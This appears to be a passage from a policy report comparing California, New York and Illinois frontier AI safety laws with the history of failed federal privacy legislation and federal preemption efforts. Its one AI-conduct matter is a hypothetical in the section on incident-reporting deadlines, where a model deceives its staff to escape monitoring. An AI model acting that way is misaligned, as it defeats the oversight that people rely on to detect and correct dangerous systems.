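Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer. Under SB 1047, a serious violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train, the cheapest the bill covered, could have brought a $10 million penalty. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but would face no fine under the act if it didn't.

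### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 repealed the entire article and replaced it with one modeled on California's SB 53, removing the ban on dangerous releases and the large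 fines. The act now takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Governors in both states rejected the same provision after their legislatures had approved it. They gave different reasons, but neither kept a narrower version. The rejections matter for the forecast because a rule against releasing a dangerous model is the closest any state has come to a power to block release.

The amended text, as the New York State Senate published it, uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk but is stricter in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects. A repeat violation can cost $3 million. However, the act has no whistleblower section and states that it creates no private right of action.

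Its most important addition is a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names their main owners and a contact person, and they must renew the statement every two years. Unlike a typical licensing agency, the office has no power under the act to refuse a statement because a model is unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

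New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, and this power could matter more than the filing. The office could ask for details of an incident, for example, without waiting for the legislature to vote. California's SB 53 gives its emergency office almost no such authority, so the legislature would have to amend the law to ask developers for more.

### Illinois and the first audit requirement

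Illinois was the next state to act. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, describes safety advocates as ready to spend 2026 putting California's law into practice. Illinois lawmakers then passed SB 315 by an overwhelming margin late in their session, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers.

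The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor with experience in frontier model safety every year. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted copies of what the company has published and any other material reasonably necessary for the job, but the company can insist that the auditor read these on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

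The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe, so a company whose framework sets a low standard can pass by meeting it. Still, an audit would have a good chance of catching the developer that skipped its laboratory test, an omission an attorney general might never hear about.

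New York first passed a similar provision, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but the amended RAISE Act does not require audits. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors will be able to audit compliance with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two laws as a framework for organizations that can assess AI systems. Neither StateScoop nor *Show Your Work* mentions any new duty on frontier developers to hire an auditor.

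Connecticut adopted only one part of the California law. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) explains that the state's SB 5 uses California's computation and revenue thresholds and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but does not require safety frameworks. The whistleblower protection is a small part of the 74-page law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026).

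The table compares the three laws that do require safety frameworks with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
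| Heavier duties | All covered developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
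| Normal incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Top penalty | 10 percent of training computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

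### Enforcement so far

No state is publicly known to have enforced any of these laws. SB 53 had been in effect for eleven months by early December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability program. He was then pursuing a case over sexualized images of adults and possibly minors that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated, and his office had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter within weeks. That kind of case is much easier to start because the images were already public.

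Eleven months without a case is not alarming by the standard of privacy law. California's privacy act took effect in January 2020, and the attorney general announced his first public settlement under it in August 2022. But privacy enforcers can check for themselves whether the opt-out link on a company's website works, while a frontier developer's compliance is mostly invisible from outside. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the first anonymized summary of them isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the state has received any.

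*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California's choices at this stage will affect how other places govern AI. That seems right for a law with so few fixed standards. If the attorney general accepts vague frameworks in the first few years, developers will reasonably conclude that vague frameworks comply.

### Colorado regulated something else

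Colorado's 2024 law has little in common with SB 53 because it concerned automated systems that help make decisions about such things as jobs and loans. Developers of these systems, and businesses that used them, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses would also have had to assess the systems and tell people when one had helped make a decision about them. The law could cover a résumé filter trained on a single computer, but not the largest model in the world unless someone adapted it or used it for such decisions.

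The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it that year before it had much effect. The law likely struggled in part because it covered so many companies. Banks, landlords, hospitals and other employers all had reason to complain, whereas SB 53 imposes its main duties on a handful of developers, most of which had already published frameworks.

In this respect, Colorado's law was like a comprehensive privacy law and SB 53 is like a sectoral one, so the failure of Colorado's law is weak evidence about SB 53. The number of state AI laws is also a poor measure of progress on catastrophic risk. Most of the new laws described in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview from Engine, a group that represents startups, have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Washington, for example, regulated companion chatbots, and Maine banned AI therapy.

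### Do these laws spread as privacy laws did?

In privacy, California acted first and the other states copied a milder bill from Washington State. The same has not happened so far with AI, where developers might have been expected to promote a weaker alternative to SB 53. New York and Illinois took their definitions almost unchanged from California. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. CSIS also sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in it.

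The difference between how state privacy laws and AI safety laws spread may be smaller than it looks. California's SB 53 was already a milder bill, since Governor Newsom had vetoed the stronger SB 1047 the year before. It resembles Virginia's privacy law more than California's, because other states copied both SB 53 and the Virginia law after industry objections had shaped them.

Later frontier AI laws have added to California's template. New York cut its own act back to California's level but kept a shorter deadline and added a regulator. Illinois then added audits. State privacy laws have followed a similar course since 2021, with states adding duties to a common text but not changing who enforces it. None of the three frontier laws lets members of the public sue over a violation, and almost no state privacy law does either.

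At least one large developer, OpenAI, has been less hostile to outside auditing than the privacy record would suggest. It supported California's two auditor laws, as Xinhua reported, and on the same day urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the auditor laws because it feared a separate California regime. A large developer can easily afford an audit and may prefer a few similar state laws to an unpredictable series of them.

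Three states are a small sample, and Democrats govern all of them. Privacy laws spread to Republican states such as Texas, Utah and Tennessee as well as Democratic ones such as Connecticut and Oregon. Until a Republican state passes a frontier safety law, it is hard to know whether the template can spread as widely.

The likeness to privacy law is weakest in how the laws work across state lines. A company can let Californians delete their data and refuse the same right to people in Ohio, but it can't easily train one model for Illinois and another for Ohio, and anyone can read a safety framework on a public website. Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three laws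 have created a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reaches much the same view.

From 2027, the strictest state deadline for reporting incidents could in practice become the deadline for all three states. Suppose a developer learns on a Monday morning that its model has deceived its staff to escape monitoring in a way that signals a catastrophic danger. New York and Illinois would require a report by Thursday morning, while California would allow 15 days. Once the company has written the report for New York, it has little reason to wait before sending it to California. Complying with all three laws instead of one therefore adds roughly the work of two more submissions.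 The states have also prepared for a federal replacement by letting developers meet the incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal standard. Illinois will accept such a standard only if it also requires comparable outside audits.

The law firms' prediction is plausible, but they base it on the design of the laws, and most of the duties they describe have not yet taken effect. The national reach of safety frameworks is also weak evidence that the states have changed anything. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. The Illinois audits will be a better test. If developers publish the results in 2028, the whole country will have information that it could not have obtained without one state's rule.

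## Why federal privacy bills have failed since 2000

In 2000 no state had a general privacy law, so Congress could have passed a national one without overriding any state's. Twenty-three states had such laws by 2026, and some of them stood to lose a lot if a federal law overrode theirs. Congress failed to pass a national law in both periods, for partly different reasons.

### The FTC asks for a law and changes its mind

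On May 22, 2000, the FTC told Congress that five years of encouraging companies to regulate themselves had not been enough. Its report, *Privacy Online* (2000), surveyed commercial websites and found that almost all of them collected personal information. In a random sample of 335 sites, 88 percent posted some kind of privacy disclosure, up from 14 percent in a similar survey two years earlier. But only 20 percent of the sites that collected personal data at least partly followed all four practices the agency considered basic: telling people about the collection, giving them a choice about further uses, letting them see and correct their data, and keeping it secure. Private "seal" programs, which certified a site's practices, covered about 8 percent of the sample.

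The FTC wanted a statute that would require consumer websites to follow these practices and let an agency write the detailed rules through ordinary federal rulemaking, without the extra steps required for rules under Section 5.

The commissioners approved the report by only 3 votes to 2. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, Swindle (2000) called it "embarrassingly flawed" and accused the majority of abandoning self-regulation without good reason. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing three days after the release, however, most members seemed interested in at least setting standards for privacy notices, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*.

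The FTC dropped its request for privacy legislation after 17 months. Timothy Muris, the chairman appointed by President George W. Bush, said in October 2001 that it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation", as the FTC reported at the time. His main evidence was the privacy notices that banks had just started sending under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which he considered a wasteful way to protect people. Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001) records two more objections, that a law about websites would ignore data companies collected offline and that it would add costs to an internet economy that was already slowing.

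Muris promised to increase the agency's privacy resources by 50 percent and to set up a national do-not-call list. Almost everyone welcomed these plans, but privacy groups and some of his fellow commissioners complained that enforcement without new laws would penalize only the companies that had already adopted fair practices (Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*). The other companies had made no privacy promises that the agency could punish them for breaking.

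His point about bank notices was fair, but once again a narrow law had become an argument against a broader one.

Even after the reversal, the Senate Commerce Committee voted 15 to 8 in May 2002 for a privacy bill by its chairman, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. The bill would have required websites to get consent before using sensitive data and allowed some private lawsuits. It would also have overridden state internet privacy laws, but hardly anyone objected because there were so few. The bill never reached the Senate floor. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Hollings lost his chairmanship.

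### The Obama proposals

*New Directions in Privacy* (MacCarthy 2010) recounts how interest in federal privacy legislation returned around 2009, when the FTC held a series of public workshops and the Obama administration began reviewing commercial privacy. In May 2010 Rick Boucher, a Virginia Democrat, and Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican, published a draft bill based on notices and opt-outs. Boucher lost his seat that November to Morgan Griffith, who in 2026 was a sponsor of the latest privacy bill. A similar bill by Senators John Kerry and John McCain in 2011 never got a committee vote.

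In February 2012, the White House published a framework called a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and asked Congress to make its seven principles law. Most of the principles derived from the 1973 report. In the meantime, the Commerce Department would bring companies and advocates together to write voluntary codes, which the FTC could enforce against companies that adopted them.

The administration was slow to follow up with its own bill. The Commerce Department didn't ask for public comments on one until 2014, and the Technology Policy Institute (2014), a Washington think tank, was among those that replied. The draft released in February 2015 would have overridden state privacy laws, left enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general with no private right of action, and given favorable treatment to companies that followed an approved code. Privacy advocates thought it was full of loopholes,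 while internet companies thought it was too burdensome. Congress never voted on it.

The voluntary talks on facial recognition give some idea of how far apart the two sides were. Privacy advocates walked out in June 2015, after 16 months. One of them wrote in Slate (2015) that no company or trade association at the last meeting would agree that a company should need consent to identify a person by name on a public street if that person has never heard of the company.

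That was odd, because most large consumer technology companies already asked for consent before using facial recognition. The advocate blamed the trade associations. An association has no customers to offend, and if only half its members meet a standard, it will oppose the standard or stay neutral, so the least careful members can keep it from supporting one.

The advocate also pointed out that, that same month, Congress had passed a law limiting government surveillance. Technology companies had lobbied for it because Edward Snowden's revelations had cost them business abroad. This suggests that the companies' support mattered, but the surveillance law also had a deadline. Part of the USA PATRIOT Act expired on June 1, 2015, so members who wanted to keep surveillance powers had to vote for something. No privacy law for companies had a similar deadline.

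### How Congress cancelled the broadband rules

In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, adopted rules that would have required internet providers to get a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive data such as browsing history and precise location. The FCC acted because it had classified broadband as a common-carrier service in 2015, which removed these companies from the FTC's authority.

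Congress cancelled the rules before most of them took effect, using the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent regulation. The Senate voted 50 to 48 in March 2017, the House followed by 215 to 205, and President Trump signed the resolution on April 3. The act also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it.

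Ordinary bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 50 senators could cancel a privacy rule that would have needed 60 to pass as a statute. Congress can cancel any protection an agency creates by regulation this way for a few months, and the window usually reopens when a new president takes office with a supportive Congress.

Supporters of repeal argued that it was unfair to hold internet providers to stricter rules than Google or Facebook, which knew at least as much about people. Congress could have extended the rules to those companies instead. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who sponsored the House version of the repeal, proposed roughly that in May 2017. Her bill required both kinds of company to get consent for sensitive data, but it did not pass. Maine passed its own consent rule for internet providers in 2019.

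### Companies begin asking for a law

Europe's GDPR took effect in May 2018, and California passed its privacy act the next month. Large companies then had reason to want a federal law, provided it replaced California's. In September 2019, 51 chief executives signed a letter from the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group, asking Congress for a national standard that would override state laws.

*Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, an article in the California Law Review, counts more than fifty proposals by US policymakers for comprehensive privacy legislation in three years. Most of them combined individual rights with internal compliance duties for companies. According to the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, bills competed for attention in Congress in 2019 and 2020, with no agreement on a front runner.

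The main disagreement was over preemption, meaning whether federal law should override state law, and over private lawsuits. Two proposals from the Senate Commerce Committee in November 2019 differed on both. The senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, wanted to let states pass stricter laws and individuals sue. The Republican chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, wanted to allow neither. The proposals were fairly similar on much of the rest, including rights to see and delete data and stricter treatment of sensitive data.

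### Three attempts at a bargain

The obvious compromise was to give companies one national law and give advocates strong duties and a right to sue. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 was the first bill offering that compromise to have the support of senior members of both parties. The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 tried it again. The SECURE Data Act of 2026, H.R. 8413, dropped the compromise.

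| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Both parties | Both parties | Eleven Republicans |
| Preemption | Ceiling, with a long list of exceptions, including Illinois's biometric act | Ceiling, with exceptions; Illinois residents could still claim the amounts set by their biometric act | Ceiling for any state law that "relates to" the bill |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, for some violations, after two years | Yes, for more violations and without the two-year wait | No |
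| Enforcers | FTC, state attorneys general, California's privacy agency | FTC, state attorneys general and other state privacy enforcers | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Limits on collection | What a requested service or a listed purpose requires | Similar to ADPPA | What the company's disclosed purposes require |
| Furthest point | Approved by full House committee, 53 to 2 | Approved by House subcommittee | Subcommittee hearing |

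The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved ADPPA on July 20, 2022. Both votes against it came from California Democrats. The bill stalled after that vote, although Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes it as failing to leave committee. In September, Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a California Democrat, said it did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's law, and she did not bring it to the floor. Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate committee, thought its enforcement was too weak and would not support it. Congressional leaders could still have attached it to the year-end spending bill, as Congress did with children's privacy legislation in 1998. They left it out, largely because California lawmakers wanted an exemption for their state, according to The Dispatch's *The States’ Approach to Artificial Intelligence, Explained*.

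The sponsors had tried to win California's support by letting the state's privacy agency enforce the federal law and by preserving Californians' right to sue over data breaches. But the bill would have ended California's power to keep passing stronger laws, which the state's members of Congress cared about most.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, announced APRA together. Cantwell had been the biggest obstacle in the Senate, so her support looked like a breakthrough. Quinlan calls the bill's preemption very broad and notes that it extended to Illinois's biometric act and Washington State's health data law. A revised text in June dropped the civil rights protections, which some Republicans disliked. Civil rights groups and several Democrats then turned against the bill, and House Republican leaders still objected to allowing private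 lawsuits. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee session to amend and vote on the bill minutes before it was due to start on June 27, and she retired at the end of that year.

Her successor, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, set up an all-Republican working group, and John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced its bill on April 21, 2026. According to *SECURE Data Act* (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026), the bill's drafters defended the lack of private lawsuits by pointing out that the common state framework does not allow them either. Virginia's model had spread so widely that House Republicans could present it as the national consensus.

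SECURE's preemption clause is much broader than those in ADPPA and APRA. The earlier bills would have displaced state laws "covered by" their provisions, while SECURE uses the phrase "relates to". The Supreme Court held in a 1993 railroad case that "covering" a subject is a more restrictive test than "relating to" it, and courts have read "relates to" very broadly in some other statutes, including the one on employee benefits. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero expect SECURE's clause to displace the states' consumer privacy laws and data broker registries, and possibly some narrower laws.

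Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes how the parties argued over the bill in June. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of ADPPA, said the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and stop Californians from deleting their data from all brokers in one step. He also thought it would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls and breach notification. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC said a company could keep using data however it liked if it said so in a privacy policy. Two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's agreement before sharing their data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often clicks "yes" without reading.

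The business case for the bill was that privacy requirements differed from state to state. Ashli Watts, who runs the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the same hearing that small businesses were struggling with these differences (IANS, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*, 2026).

The House has not voted on the bill. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two committees on the day Joyce introduced it. In late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the IAPP's Washington office, told Quinlan that the chance of any comprehensive privacy law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". SECURE will expire with this Congress in early January 2027.

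### Who gains and who loses from a ceiling

An example with invented numbers helps explain why a bill can improve protection for most Americans and still fail. Suppose legal protection is scored out of 10. California has 12 percent of the population and a score of 8. Other states with privacy laws have 40 percent and a score of 4. The remaining 48 percent of Americans have a score of 0. The average score per American is then (0.12 × 8) + (0.40 × 4) + (0.48 × 0) = 2.56.

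| | California | Other states with laws | States without laws | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.56 |
| Ceiling at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Floor at 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5.36 |
| Ceiling at 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Floor at 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |

A federal ceiling of 5 nearly doubles average protection and helps 88 percent of people, but it cuts Californians' protection by three points. California's members of Congress represent only Californians, and in 2022 they made up about a fifth of House Democrats and included the Speaker.

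Letting California keep its law would raise the average by only 0.36 points, but companies would have to follow California's rules as well as the national ones. Avoiding California's rules was a large part of why they wanted a federal law, so they would have little reason to support the floor at 5, and the bill would lose most of its business backing.

The bottom half of the table shows why advocates fear weak ceilings. A ceiling at 3 raises the national average slightly but reduces protection for 52 percent of the population. The table also shows why advocates connect preemption with private lawsuits. If the FTC and state attorneys general enforce only a small fraction of violations, a law that scores 5 on paper may be worth 3 in practice, and the bill would then hurt a majority of people instead of helping 88 percent. ADPPA's supporters and critics disagreed partly about whether its ceiling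 was really a 5 or a 3.

The example ignores that states have been strengthening their laws. A state at 4 today might have reached 6 in ten years, but a ceiling would stop it at 5. Congress could reduce that loss by giving the ceiling an expiry date, as it once did in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The example also treats protection as a single number. Judging from Pallone's list, a ceiling might remove a right that a state's residents value even if their overall protection improved.

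Neither privacy advocates nor companies urgently need a federal deal. Advocates can win stronger laws in some states without Congress. Companies dislike the patchwork of state laws, but most of those laws follow a model that companies helped to spread, and almost none let individuals sue. A federal law would have to leave both sides better off than they are under state laws.

### Strahilevitz's theory

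Americans and Europeans have fairly similar attitudes to privacy but very different laws. In *Toward a Positive Theory of Privacy Law*, Strahilevitz (2013) attributes the difference mainly to the political strength of the businesses that profit from data, and argues that the structure of older law helps determine how strong those businesses become.

The lack of a general privacy law in the United States makes it harder to pass one. European countries have general privacy laws with open-ended wording, so a regulator can object as soon as a company invents a new use of personal data. In the United States, a new use is usually legal until Congress deals with it specifically. In the meantime, companies build businesses on it and can pay for lobbying to protect it. People also get used to it and hand over much of the information that a law would have protected, which leaves them with less to protect.

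Strahilevitz adds that data mining does not harm every voter. Wealthier, better-educated people who are good credit risks may get discounts when companies know more about them, and they are more likely to vote and follow legislation. People who care most about their privacy tend to have less political influence. He concludes that reformers should try to change the structure of American privacy law before arguing about its content.

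Replying in *Privacy Law*, Allen (2013) doubted the benefits because companies that save money through data mining may keep it, and whether they lower their prices depends on competition in each industry. She agreed about the lobbying, and added that European law treats data protection as a fundamental right, which limits what lobbyists can achieve there.

The growth of online advertising fits the theory well. The FTC's 2000 report put American internet advertising revenue at $4.6 billion for 1999, and the industry put it at about $210 billion for 2022, when ADPPA stalled. A law in 2000 would have faced opposition from a much smaller industry. Strahilevitz himself examined the exception, the do-not-call list, which took more than a decade to establish despite being enormously popular.

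The theory fits events after 2018 less well. California passed its law when Google and Facebook were near the height of their power, and other states followed. The largest companies then started lobbying for a federal law, so their political influence affected the content of the bills more than the demand for them. Ballot initiatives explain why California passed its law, but not why Maryland and Delaware passed theirs.

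Delay also created a second group, which Strahilevitz did not discuss, that would lose influence under a federal ceiling. California has a privacy agency with a guaranteed budget, attorneys general have privacy units and a consortium, and legislators in 23 states have sponsored privacy laws that passed. None of these institutions or laws existed in its present form when Muris decided that it was too soon for legislation.

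### Lobbying, committees or preemption?

Lobbying is the best explanation for the period before 2018. The states had little to lose from preemption then, and they put up little fight when Hollings's bill and the Obama draft included it. Companies opposed nearly every binding proposal, including narrow ones. Even so, the advocate who wrote in Slate thought that without the lobbying Congress would have passed only some modest laws, such as a bill on data brokers, and not a comprehensive one. And in 2001 the FTC withdrew its request for legislation after an election changed its chairman, when the country was focused on terrorism.

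Divided committee jurisdiction explains the failures since 2000 less well than it explains the sectoral laws of the twentieth century. One committee had enough jurisdiction to write ADPPA and approve it almost unanimously, partly because the bill left hospitals and banks largely to their existing statutes, which kept other committees out of the argument. SECURE went to both the Judiciary Committee and Energy and Commerce, but disagreement between them was not the reason it stalled.

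Committees do help explain why narrow bills keep moving. In June 2026 leading House members agreed on a bipartisan children's online safety bill with privacy and data broker provisions (Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026)). In September a subcommittee set aside a social media ban for children and advanced a bill on parental consent (Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026)). Congress was also considering a rewrite of financial privacy law that would strengthen people's rights over their data as part of a bargain with banks (PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026)). Congress could pass all of these without settling whether Californians keep their general privacy law.

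Preemption explains ADPPA's failure better than anything else, since the bill had passed its committee and the main objections in the House came from one state. APRA's collapse had more causes. Democrats withdrew their support over civil rights, and Republican leaders opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue. That second objection would exist even if no state had a privacy law, but it is hard to separate from preemption because Republicans and companies were being asked to accept lawsuits in exchange for preemption.

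Privacy was also rarely important enough for anyone to push a bill through Congress. In a poll the FTC cited in 2000, 82 percent of people in online households thought the government should regulate how companies use personal information. But David Saunders, a privacy lawyer at McDermott Will & Schulte, told Quinlan that members of Congress put the economy, immigration and national security ahead of privacy. A bill that needs the support of 60 senators, two committee chairs and the Speaker can fail because one of them is unenthusiastic.

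Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, reports that Pallone is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee and lists federal privacy legislation among the committee's possible priorities. EPIC expects many new bills and hearings after years of relative quiet, according to Newsroom America's *EPIC Vows to Be "Your Voice in the Room" as New Congress* (2026). Pallone has shown he can write a bill that most Republicans on the committee will vote for. He will still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, and his bill will have to account for more state laws than in 2022, when there were five.

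Timing may matter for AI too. In 2023 a lawyer quoted by The Dispatch suggested that Congress might find AI easier to regulate than privacy, because a broad AI bill had just died in California and the state's delegation would have no such law to defend. California has since passed SB 53, and New York and Illinois have followed.

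## Federal attempts to regulate frontier AI or override the states

In its first vote on state AI laws, in July 2025, the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI and set no federal rules. No state had a frontier safety law in force at the time, so Congress could have written national rules without displacing any such law. Bills with real safety duties arrived in 2026, after California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that a federal bill might displace.

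### The moratorium

The proposal began in the tax and spending bill that House Republicans passed by a single vote in May 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but the bill has to deal with taxes and spending. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, so that states taking the money could not enforce their AI laws.

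Forty attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing the ban. The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had sponsored the 2017 repeal of the broadband privacy rules as a House member. Her state had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for such laws, but she withdrew her support about a day later, saying Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. She thus used the failure of federal privacy legislation as an argument for letting states regulate AI.

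Fewer senators opposed the provision than voted to remove it. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clearly going to lose, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The vote is also weak evidence of how senators would vote on a bill that replaced state rules with federal ones.

House Republican leaders looked for a way to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill that autumn, but gave up in early December.

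### The order of December 11, 2025

Days later, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits, federal funding and existing agency powers.

Trump directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He suggested arguing that the laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most of the farmers it affected were elsewhere. He also suggested arguing that state laws conflict with existing federal rules, but there is no federal statute on frontier AI safety for SB 53 to conflict with.

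The department's best-known case concerned discrimination by automated systems, not frontier safety. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on such discrimination. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. Colorado replaced the law before a court decided whether it was valid.

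The order also revived the broadband condition that the Senate had just rejected. The Commerce Department was to list state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose part of their remaining broadband funding. This threat probably matters more to a poor rural state than to California. None of the three states with frontier laws backed down, and New York and Illinois enacted theirs after the order.

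The FTC's task was to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful AI answers, and it proposed a policy statement on this in July 2026. Whether or not this argument works against Colorado, it hardly applies to SB 53, which does not regulate a model's answers.

Trump asked his advisers for a legislative proposal, and the White House sent Congress its framework in March 2026. The framework proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their laws protecting children, and control over their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Frontier safety laws mostly regulate development,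 so they would be among the first preempted, while popular laws, such as those protecting children, would mostly remain.

SB 53 was still in force a year after the order. The most useful part of the order was probably its request to Congress, since only Congress could grant it.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, House Energy and Commerce Committee members Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Most of it dealt with other subjects, including the AI workforce, fraud and an extension of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

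The draft Great American AI Act's frontier rules resembled California's, requiring published safety frameworks and using the same thresholds for revenue and harm. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would also have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, into law.

In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the national standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

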